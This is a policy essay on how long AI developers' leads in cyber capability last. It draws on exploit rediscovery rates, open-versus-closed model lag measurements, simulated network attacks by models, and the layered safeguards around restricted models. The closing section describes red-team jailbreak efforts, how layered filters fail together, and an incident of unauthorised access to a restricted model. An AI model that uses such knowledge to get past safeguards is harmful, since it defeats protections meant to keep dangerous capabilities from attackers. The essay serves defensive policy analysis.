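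EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in Windows' file-sharing software. The agency had reportedly used it for more than five years when it learned that someone had stolen it. Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017. A month later a group called the Shadow Brokers published the exploit, and on 12 May the WannaCry worm began using it to spread. WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers and disrupted British hospitals. The NSA lost its monopoly because its own security failed, not because someone else found the flaw independently, and publication made the exploit available even to people who could not have found the flaw themselves.

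Exploit developers don't seem to have expected this kind of loss. Shortly before the leak, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) reported that none of the developers interviewed thought they had lost an exploit to a leak. Most blamed routine changes to the software and, less often, another researcher finding the same flaw.

#### How often others find the same flaw

A government has more reason to keep a software flaw secret if outsiders are unlikely to find it too. Ablon and Bogart, of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied a private group's collection of just over 200 exploits spanning 14 years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of the flaws. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* took this as a sign that prompt disclosure may bring relatively little benefit, if outsiders find the flaws known to government agencies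 at a similar rate.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) counted duplicate reports of serious flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL, and found higher rates of rediscovery. Its first version put the rate at 15 to 20 per cent within a year, according to The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. A revision that October put it at 12.7 per cent for all the software together, with yearly rates from 10.8 per cent for Chrome to 21.9 per cent for Android.

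By the same rule as for the protected time, a constant yearly chance of rediscovery gives these expected waits:

| Estimate | Chance of rediscovery in a year | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart | 5.7% | 17.5 years |
| Herr and colleagues, July 2017 | 15 to 20% | 5 to 6.7 years |
| Herr and colleagues, October 2017, Chrome | 10.8% | 9.3 years |
| Herr and colleagues, October 2017, Android | 21.9% | 4.6 years |

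These waits are for a single flaw. An agency that holds 50 flaws will lose its monopoly on at least one of them much sooner. Even if each flaw has only a 5.7 per cent chance of being rediscovered within a year, and the discoveries are independent, the chance that nobody rediscovers any of the 50 in that year is 0.943^50, or about 5 per cent.

Much of the gap between the estimates comes from what each study counted. RAND studied flaws held by a group that built working exploits from them, and counted a rediscovery only if an outsider made the flaw public. Herr and colleagues counted a rediscovery whenever two parties reported the same bug, even if one was Google's own automated testing system, and some of the bugs may not have been exploitable.

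The July figures also contained errors. Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, explained that many of the Chrome duplicates came from the automated system alone, or from one person reporting a bug more than once. They also admitted overstating what their results implied about the NSA. The abstract of the first version, by Herr and colleagues, had suggested that rediscovered NSA flaws might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year, but nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows enough about the flaws those agencies hold to say.

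The 17.5-year figure also conflicts with another RAND result, Ablon and Bogart's estimate that an exploit lives for 6.9 years on average. That average corresponds to a yearly chance of about 14 per cent, which is well within the revised range from Herr and colleagues, so the two studies disagree less than it appears from their headline numbers. The two RAND figures differ partly because 5.7 per cent is a median over years that varied widely, and partly because the life expectancy comes from 127 exploits chosen from the full set. That selection left out flaws in abandoned software and flaws that disappeared when programmers revised the code.

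The chance also varies over time. A quarter of RAND's exploits lasted about 18 months or less, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. In the Chrome and Android data, over 60 per cent of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report, partly because people have little reason to report a bug once a fix is public.

Both studies probably underestimate the risk, because neither could count rediscoveries that stayed secret. In The Intercept (2017), Jason Healey of Columbia University made this objection to the RAND study, saying that critics of government stockpiles worry most about flaws that other states and criminals have found and kept to themselves.

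Both studies also predate AI tools that search for flaws. People who run the same model on the same code may find the same flaws, but they disagree about how often this happens. In a mailing-list exchange archived by Openwall (2026), one participant had reported about a dozen flaws to a major project and hadn't heard that any were duplicates. Another put more trust in someone who handled such reports and had said that duplicates were a problem.

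### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that generated unusually fluent text, but published only a small version. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* lists spam and offensive or racist output among the reasons OpenAI gave. OpenAI also worried about fake news and impersonation. It published larger versions in May and August while it studied the risks.

Also in August, two researchers from Brown University published their own version of the full-size model, which they said had taken about $50,000 worth of cloud computing to train. This ended the monopoly about six months after OpenAI's announcement, although OpenAI's weights had not leaked. OpenAI released the full model in November, nearly nine months after the announcement.

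When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. People found the full model's text only slightly more credible than text from the next largest version, which was already public. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's output, but the company thought the detector too unreliable to use alone. It had also concluded that developers could coordinate on when to publish, though with difficulty.

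The lack of misuse doesn't show that the delay was useful, because GPT-2 may have been too weak to do much harm. OpenAI did learn more about the model before releasing it, but it could have studied the risks just as well if there had been no real danger.

### What carries over to AI models

A stolen bomb design saved Soviet scientists time, but they still needed years to build the bomb. The criminals who got the EternalBlue exploit could use it almost at once. Stealing model weights is closer to stealing the exploit, since the thief needs only enough computers to run them. Stealing a developer's training methods is more like atomic spying, because the thief must still gather the hardware and train a model. A developer whose monopoly survives the theft of its methods might therefore lose it immediately if someone steals the weights.

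Advanced chips are AI's nearest equivalent to uranium, and the United States restricts their export. But Groves controlled nearly all the known uranium when it had little civilian use, while companies in many countries already own AI chips or rent them out. Running a finished model also takes far fewer chips than training one, so a chip shortage can delay a rival's model but does much less to restrict use once somebody publishes the weights.

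Most American forecasts in the 1940s were wrong by years even though the Americans were watching only one rival, and AI developers have many. RedMonk tracks 96 models, of which 51 per cent are open in some form. In May 2026, a month after Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) rated a competitor's model as equally good at that task. In this respect GPT-2 looks like a better guide than the bomb, although far fewer groups can afford to develop a leading model now than could afford $50,000 in 2019.

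The rediscovery rates are a weaker guide to AI models. They measure how often someone else finds a particular flaw, whereas a capable model can find many flaws. A rival with an equally good model gains that ability all at once, even if the two models never find the same flaw. An average wait of seven or even 17 years for one flaw is therefore no reason to expect a lead in finding flaws generally to last as long.

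A monopoly's length also matters less than what defenders can do while it lasts. Four years were not enough for the United States to build a defence against atomic bombs, and when the monopoly ended, officials called for massive military spending instead, as Burr notes. Software may be easier to defend, because a fix protects everyone who installs it, but installing fixes also takes time. Microsoft released its fix for the EternalBlue flaw two months before WannaCry, and the worm still infected hundreds of thousands of computers that lacked it.

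## How long does a frontier developer's lead last, and what ends it?

Open models have recently taken about three to ten months to catch up with leading closed ones, depending on which skills people test and how. That is close to the length of OpenAI's monopoly on GPT-2, which lasted about six months, and far shorter than the four-year atomic monopoly. A developer can stay ahead for much longer by releasing a better model before rivals match the last one, but this doesn't contain the older capability, which anyone can download once open models catch up to it.

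### How far behind open models are

The broadest measure comes from the research institute Epoch AI, which combines scores on many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, it found that the best open models were three months behind the best closed ones on average. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, repeated the comparison for the period since January 2026.

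Government institutes, mainly Britain's AISI and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have looked at cyber skills in particular. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers the predecessor of GLM-5.3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers the institutes' joint test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The Straits Times reported CAISI's later estimate for GLM-5.3.

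| Measured by | Date | Method | How far behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Index of many benchmarks | 3 months on average, about 7 points |
| Edwards and Emberson | May 2026 | Same index, since January 2026 | 4 months on average, 8 points |
| AISI | July 2026 | Finds the closed models that did equally well on cyber tests and compares release dates | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
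| CAISI | July 2026 | Matches GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models | About 4 months on cyber skills, 6 overall |
| UK AISI and CAISI | July 2026 | Kimi K3 on exploit-building and one simulated network | "Significantly below" the closed frontier, with no figure in months |
| CAISI, in The Straits Times | September 2026 | GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks | About 4 months |
| Epoch's cyber index | After GLM-5.3's release | Combined cyber benchmarks | GLM-5.3 6 to 7 months behind |

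Any estimate of the lag based on a single model is uncertain. In the data behind Epoch AI's index, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 151.6. That falls between GPT-5.1 from November 2025 and GPT-5.2 from December, which suggests a lag of four to five months. But Epoch's margin of error for that score runs from 148.4 to 159.3, a range that includes both GPT-5, then eight months old, and GPT-5.5, which came out three days after Kimi K2.6. An average over several models is steadier, though it doesn't show how the lag differs between skills.

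Those differences are one reason the figures don't match. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 with the general ability of a closed model from December and the cyber skills of one from February. The gap grew by a month on Epoch's general index but shrank on AISI's cyber tests. Both results could be right if open developers have worked especially hard on coding and security.

The measured lead also depends on the length of the task. On 70 short cyber tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, a simulated attack with 32 steps, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI gives the second result less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls halfway lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan. A human attacker could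 help the model keep track of the plan, so the four-month figure may be more relevant to misuse by skilled people.

Lower cost can shrink the gap further. A full run at The Last Ones cost about $85 with the closed models that AISI used for comparison, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one closed-model run.

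All these methods are also retrospective. They find the closed model that an open one has already matched, which is weak evidence of how soon an open model will match the current leader. AISI made this point about its own July estimate, which compared GLM-5.2 with closed models from before the large jumps of April 2026.

The figures in months are also weak evidence about the lead in biology. But SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested GLM-5.2 on biological tasks and found it a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

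#### Models that nobody outside has seen

A developer's true lead is longer than the measured one, because outsiders count from a closed model's release rather than its completion. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open model matches it in August. Outsiders will record a gap of four months, but the lead lasted seven. Tech Jacks Solutions, a business technology website, therefore calls Epoch's figure of four months a minimum and guesses that the real lag may be six or eight months or more, but nobody outside the companies has the dates to check.

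Open developers also finish their models before they publish them, so part of the error cancels out. Z.ai, for example, held back GLM-5.3's weights for an unknown time before announcing the model and for two weeks afterward. The months when a model is hidden give defenders a head start only if the developer lets them use it.

### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and its restrictions on 7 April 2026 (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Anthropic was mainly worried about the model's ability to build exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reports that the model could turn flaws into components of an attack and then join them into a complete one. An attacker also needs to find flaws, which is a separate skill, and Anthropic's lead was much clearer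 in building exploits than in finding flaws.

#### GPT-5.5 and the end of the monopoly

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days later. Within a week, AISI reported that the new model had completed The Last Ones in two of ten runs, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). No model before Mythos Preview had completed it. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI took GPT-5.5's result as a sign that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models.

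If the capability is attacking a small, weakly defended network without human help, Anthropic's monopoly lasted about two weeks. After that, Anthropic shared the lead with OpenAI, whose GPT-5.5 was also closed but was sold to the public with safeguards.

Anthropic's monopoly on exploit-building probably lasted longer. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen public benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit-building, to check whether Anthropic had exaggerated, as some people concluded from GPT-5.5's results. It found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. The margins of error, 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5, are wide and overlap.

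Epoch gives two reasons why Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had looked equal. Some testers had used an early internal version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Both models also scored near the maximum on several older benchmarks, which left little room for a better model to score higher. On ExploitBench, a newer and harder test built around flaws in Google Chrome's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview averaged 9.9 points out of 16 and GPT-5.5 averaged 5.5, according to gentic.news. Mythos Preview also cost $36,428 to run, about twelve times as much as GPT-5.5, so the comparison favours whoever has the larger budget.

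OpenAI soon narrowed this gap as well. By late June a specialised version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, beat Anthropic's newer Claude Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). If those benchmarks are a fair guide, the monopoly on exploit-building lasted at most eleven weeks. But many cyber benchmarks were saturated by then, so it may have lasted somewhat longer.

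Anthropic may never have had a monopoly on finding flaws. Epoch AI judged Mythos Preview very good at it, perhaps as good as an elite researcher, but thought earlier models were already very good too. The security company AISLE claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool, and raised four false alarms. Its partners found many more flaws than usual in other software, but they also spent much more on looking. Epoch thinks the model's main advantage was that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious, which saves human reviewers' time.

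#### The open models arrive

Three open models narrowed the lead of closed models in three months. In June, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of The Last Ones on average and scored 24 per cent on ExploitBench. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by the 27th. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench. It never reached that benchmark's top level, which requires running code of the attacker's choice on the target, while the best closed models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

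Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. By then four publicly released closed models had done it, and the best of them succeeded six or seven times in ten. Closed models therefore led by under four months in completing the attack at least once, and they were still ahead in completing it reliably. Which lead matters more depends on the attacker, since a criminal who can try a hundred companies doesn't need a tool that works every time.

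Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published the weights two weeks later. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic then compared it with Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). On a second, internal test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took over the target program in 4 per cent and Mythos Preview in 6 per cent. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded at none.

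Differences this small could easily be due to chance. If the 410 attempts were independent, the results would be consistent with anything from a slight advantage for GLM-5.3 to a success rate for Mythos Preview about 50% higher than GLM-5.3's. On the second test, the models differ by two tasks. The results rule out a very large gap in exploit-building on these tests, but they can't show that the two models are equal.

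In another trial, Anthropic's researchers gave a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, public information about two known Chrome flaws. The model combined the flaws into one working exploit, which took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of computing and cost $20.40. The exploit could have been used against anyone whose browser was out of date.

Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason for caution here too, since evidence that open rivals are dangerous could lead to rules that help its sales. But Anthropic doesn't gain much by announcing that a free model nearly matches one it offers only to selected customers.

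Z.ai's own figures are less favourable to GLM-5.3. The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, against 78.0 for Mythos 5. In a timed test, GLM-5.3 completed 105 attack-building tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247. Nobody had independently verified these scores. GLM-5.3 led only on CyberGym, by 84.5 per cent to 83.8, and Epoch AI had already described that benchmark as essentially saturated.

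Part of the disagreement comes from comparing against different models, since Mythos 5 is modestly better than Mythos Preview. Part may come from scoring, because ExploitBench gives points for partial progress toward an exploit, while Fasano and colleagues counted only complete exploits. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for cyber tasks so far but put it about four months behind the leading American systems, which is compatible with both sets of numbers. An open model in September 2026 could be close to what Anthropic had in April and still be well behind what American companies had by September.

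### A new lead at a higher level

When GLM-5.3's weights became public, the best closed models were about to improve again. AISI and the American company SpecterOps had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated corporate network with much stronger defences than The Last Ones. The designers planted no route to the target, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found no complete route when it reviewed the network, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would get through.

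AISI published the results on 1 December. The models had to recover a stored form of an administrator's password from the most protected part of the network, and AISI gave them no hints.

| Model | Released | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

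According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the two successful models formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and nobody was watching the network for intruders. A standard Windows protection for passwords was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a mistake in the router settings also let the models reach internal systems from the start, though they still had no login details. GPT-5.6 Sol probably had the same advantage, and if so, the mistake can't explain why it failed every time while its successors always succeeded.

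The published results cover only these three OpenAI models, so there is no direct evidence of how an open model would do. Diario TI reports that Peter Haigh of the NCSC expects open models to have this capability during 2027. That would be a lead of four to about sixteen months from GPT-6 Astra's release, and the lower end would fit the recent pattern.

A developer's lead, then, keeps restarting at a higher level of capability, so closed release needs a separate justification at each level. Anthropic can no longer keep the exploit-building ability of April 2026 away from people who can run GLM-5.3, whatever it does with Mythos Preview. OpenAI may still be able to keep the abilities of GPT-6.2 Astra away from them for some months.

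### What ends a lead

A thief could end a lead overnight by stealing the weights. Rivals usually end it more slowly by training their own models, though several things help them do this faster than the first developer did.

#### Independent training

Catching up can take little new work, as GLM-5.3 shows. It was released about two months after GLM-5.2. Z.ai said it built both from the same base model and trained GLM-5.3 further on longer and more varied practice tasks, according to The Standard. Axios adds that these included cyber tasks in controlled environments.

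Training by trial and error suits exploit-building because a computer can check whether an exploit works. The developer rewards the model for each success, without needing a better model to learn from. Skills that are harder to check, such as planning a laboratory experiment, may take longer to reproduce.

#### Falling compute needs

Developers also keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power (compute). Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two effects of this in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model of a given ability as the compute required falls. The performance effect is that everyone, including the leaders, gets a better model from the compute they already have. The developers with the most compute therefore tend to reach new capabilities first, and others reach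 the same level later.

This gives a rough way to estimate a lead. Suppose the compute needed for a given level halves every H months, and the leader uses R times as much as a follower whose budget stays the same. The follower reaches the leader's present level after

H × log₂(R) months

If the compute requirement halves every 8 months (H = 8) and has to fall to a quarter of its starting level (R = 4), it has to halve twice, which takes 16 months. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives 8 months as its central estimate of the halving time, with a range of about 5 to 14 months.

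Actual followers have been much quicker than the formula implies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 11 times as much compute to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5. The formula gives a lag of about 28 months for that ratio, but Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 to GPT-5's 150.0. Efficiency gains alone would explain this only if the compute requirement had halved about every seven weeks.

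Epoch marks its figure for GPT-5 as speculative, and OpenAI may have spent heavily on things the index doesn't measure. Even so, the mismatch is large enough to suggest that followers have other help.

#### Published methods and staff

Some of the information that helps rivals catch up is public. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024 without explaining in detail how it had trained the model. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a comparable model, R1, along with a paper describing its method, which other developers could then use as a starting point. Just knowing that something is possible also helps rivals decide which experiments are worth paying for. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview may have had this effect on exploit-building, though there is no way to measure it.

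People who change companies also take knowledge with them, including knowledge of what failed, which rarely appears in papers. In 2025 Meta hired researchers from OpenAI and other leading laboratories. Its open model Llama 4 Maverick had scored about 134 on Epoch's index that April, and its closed model Muse Spark scored about 155 a year later. Meta also spent heavily on computing, so the gain can't be credited to the new staff alone. Hiring seems more likely to produce closed rivals than open ones, because the companies that can pay researchers the most usually want to sell access to their models.

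#### Distillation

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude, which means training their own models on its outputs. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US congressional committee the same month.

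People disagree about how much of the catch-up this explains. Anthropic argued that the Chinese companies' progress depended significantly on copied capabilities and therefore did not prove that American chip controls had failed. Anthropic supports those controls, so it has a stake in the answer.

Its own numbers make a large effect more plausible for some companies than for others. Even if each of DeepSeek's exchanges ran to 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), they would total 1.5 billion tokens, about one ten-thousandth of the 14.8 trillion used to train DeepSeek's V3 model. A small set of well-chosen examples can still matter a lot late in training, when a developer teaches a model to reason or use tools. MiniMax allegedly had nearly 90 times as many exchanges as DeepSeek.

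Distillation seems a weak explanation for GLM-5.3's ability to build exploits. Anthropic didn't name Z.ai in its February accusation. Only selected organisations could use Mythos Preview, and Anthropic had fitted its public successor, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards against hacking. Z.ai could have learned something from GPT-5.5, which was on general sale, or from older models. But Z.ai says it trained GLM-5.3 on tasks with checkable answers, and if that is true, it is enough to account for most of the improvement. Distillation may have mattered more earlier, by giving open developers a good general model to start from.

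### What could make a lead longer

#### Chip controls

The United States limits chip exports to China, where the strongest open models come from. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, told Axios that China lacks both the chips and the data to build a competitive frontier model. CAISI's finding that GLM-5.3 was still four months behind fits this view. With unlimited chips, Chinese developers could presumably run more experiments and close the gap faster.

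Export controls on chips have not prevented open models from reaching each new level within months, and Chinese companies have found ways around them. The Wall Street Journal described in November 2025 how one company got access to Nvidia's top chips (the story is listed in *Operation Endgame targets global malware networks*, a news digest from ASPI, an Australian research institute). Z.ai also avoided paying for a new base model, because the training that improved GLM-5.3 started from a finished one. The controls probably lengthen the lead, but nobody can observe how long it would be without them. They also don't restrict open releases by American companies, and OpenAI and Google have both published model weights.

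#### Concentrated compute

If the richest companies keep increasing their spending faster than everyone else, R in the formula above will grow, and so will the lag. Tech Jacks Solutions regards the difference in compute spending as the main structural cause of the gap. The rise in Epoch's average from three months to four is weak evidence for this, because the gap in points barely changed and its margin of error is 7 to 11 points.

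In the comparison of GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5, an elevenfold advantage gave a lead of less than six months. The lag grows with the logarithm of the advantage, R, so doubling R adds only one halving time, or about seven weeks at the pace implied by those two models. A leader would have to outspend its rivals by implausibly large amounts to gain years this way, unless they lost their other ways of catching up.

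#### Keeping the best models private

By keeping its best model secret, a developer could deny rivals both outputs to copy and the knowledge that a capability exists. This would help most against distillation, and much less against a rival already training for the same skill, as OpenAI evidently was when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Secrecy also hurts defenders, who can't prepare for a capability they haven't heard of. Limited access, which Anthropic chose, gives up some secrecy so that defenders can use the model.

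#### AI-assisted research

A leader whose models speed up its own research could pull away from everyone else, perhaps without its lead in months growing. If everyone's progress becomes twice as fast and followers stay four months behind, the gap in ability doubles.

The measurements so far don't show leaders pulling away. Epoch's estimate of the general lag rose by a month, and AISI's estimate of the cyber lag fell by two or three. Followers can also use good models for research, including open ones. However, AISI said that cyber progress in 2026 had outpaced its forecasts even though it kept raising them, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. GPT-6 Astra, which came about two months after GPT-5.6 Sol, completed Zero Energy every time, while Sol never did. If jumps like that become common in closed models and open ones can't repeat them, the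 leads measured so far will be a poor guide to future ones.

#### Rivals that stop publishing weights

A lead would last longest if the followers kept their own models closed, and there are some signs that they are starting to. In Epoch's data, Alibaba published the weights of a large Qwen3 model in 2025 but offered Qwen 3.6 Plus only as a service in 2026. Meta did the same with Muse Spark, after publishing Llama 4. A company that has caught up has less need to attract users by publishing weights, and a dangerous capability gives it another reason to keep a model closed.

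Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 shows that this is still far from a general rule. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how Z.ai published the model's weights after the two-week delay, under a licence that allows almost any use. Z.ai also defended openness on principle, arguing that small security teams and free software developers should have such tools without depending on a few closed suppliers.

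A Lawfare column concludes that dangerous models can't be kept from bad actors, and that governments should prepare for a time when anyone can run a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. The events of 2026 support the column's prediction better than its advice. Open models seem likely to reach that level, perhaps within months. But defenders can fix a lot of software in a few months if they get the model early and attackers can't get past the restrictions in the meantime.

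## How well can a gate resist being bypassed?

A lead of a few months gives defenders time only if attackers can't use the closed model in the meantime. By the end of 2025, AISI had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested, but the best safeguards had become much harder to bypass. Whether they are good enough depends on who the attackers are and how much harm one success can do.

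### The layers of a gate

Developers combine several kinds of protection, since each has gaps that another may cover.

| Layer | What it should stop | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting of users | Strangers and known criminals opening an account | An approved user misuses the model or loses control of an account |
| Trained refusals | Plainly harmful requests | The model doesn't recognise a request as harmful |
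| Filters on requests and answers | Harmful exchanges that the model would have allowed | Attack and defence can look identical |
| Monitoring and bans | Repeated attempts, and misuse that shows only over many requests | The harm comes first, or the user returns under another name |
| Security of the weights | Theft of the model itself | A state's best hackers make the theft a priority |
| Control of staff and contractors | Misuse and theft by insiders | Some people need access to do their jobs |

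The filters are usually separate AI models, called classifiers, that check the main model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic explains that in Claude Fable 5, they block clearly harmful requests, requests that could serve either a good or a bad purpose, and a safety margin of requests that are very likely harmless. Blocked requests go to a less capable model. The margin was very wide at launch, and Anthropic later narrowed it for biology, once the classifier could better tell harmless requests from dangerous ones. A wide margin makes the filters harder to bypass, but it also blocks more legitimate users.

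Monitoring works better when the developer keeps records, but many business customers dislike this. Anthropic required 30 days of data retention for Fable 5 so that it could study bypasses and fix them. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system Anthropic has since introduced for businesses, which combines automated monitoring with no data retention. The system should still catch misuse as it happens, but a bypass discovered weeks later will presumably be harder to investigate.

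Three layers that each stop 90 per cent of misuse would let through only one attempt in a thousand if their failures were independent, but often they aren't. A request that looks like ordinary security work may get past the model's training, the filter and the human reviewer for the same reason. In the worst case, three layers stop no more misuse than one.

### Few trusted users or the general public

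Anthropic used two different gates for nearly the same model. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* describes how Anthropic relies on strict filters for Fable 5, which is open to the public, and vets users of Mythos 5, which lacks the strict safeguards on biology and hacking. OpenAI also requires organisations to register before using its models that are best at exploiting software flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

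A public service has to withstand misuse by anyone who opens an account. If it has 100 million users and one in a million wants to do serious harm, 100 people are testing the filters, and each can try many times. The developer therefore depends mostly on refusals, filters and monitoring.

A service open only to a few vetted organisations has far fewer people who could misuse it, but anyone who gets in meets little further resistance. The main dangers are stolen accounts, careless partners and dishonest insiders. Suppose 200 organisations each give 20 employees access, and each employee has a 1 in 10,000 chance per month of misusing the model or losing control of the account. The chance that at least one of the 4,000 does so in a given month is 1 − 0.9999^4000, or about 33 per cent. Adding partners helps more defenders but also raises that chance.

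Something like this may have happened to Claude Mythos Preview. On 21 April 2026, two weeks after Anthropic announced the model, Bloomberg reported that a small group had unauthorised access to it. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group also drew on information from an earlier data breach at another company, according to Fortune (2026). Bloomberg said the group had used the model continuously since its release, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access.

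Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. It had so far found no compromise of its own systems. If Bloomberg's account is right, the weak point was the vendor, and two weeks of monitoring didn't stop the group even though the service had few users to watch. But the group had reached only the service, not the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off its access.

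A more serious allegation has less support. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) cites a Semafor report, based on one unnamed source, that the White House suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House hadn't mentioned this when they discussed Fable 5, and that it blocks access to its products from inside China. The group could still have gained access through intermediaries outside China.

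### How much effort a bypass takes

The clearest measurements come from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. AISI's experts pose as attackers and time how long they need to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works across a wide range of harmful requests. They tested two leading systems released six months apart. The earlier one took them 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness. They had to develop a new attack for the later one, which took more than seven hours, or about 40 times as long.

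That is progress, but two systems are weak evidence of a trend, and both tests concerned biological misuse, which is among the areas that developers defend best. Seven hours is also only one working day. It would deter a curious amateur, and AISI expects a novice to take far longer than its experts did, but a criminal group could pay someone to do the work.

The jailbreaks that AISI found also elicited forbidden information almost as accurately as a similar model with no safeguards would give it. But AISI cautions that its measure of effort doesn't cover whether a novice could use the answers, so bypassing a safeguard doesn't necessarily mean that an attack would succeed.

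Resistance to jailbreaks varies widely between developers and subjects. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, while others took specialists many hours. The same model was often much easier to jailbreak on subjects other than biology. AISI suggests that a subject with fewer harmless uses may be easier to defend. Few people have a harmless reason to ask for help making a virus more dangerous, but programmers look for flaws in software every day. The seven-hour figure is therefore probably too optimistic for exploit-building.

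More capable models don't necessarily have better safeguards either. When AISI compared models' general ability with their resistance to attack in a public competition, ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The developer's effort seems to matter most. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

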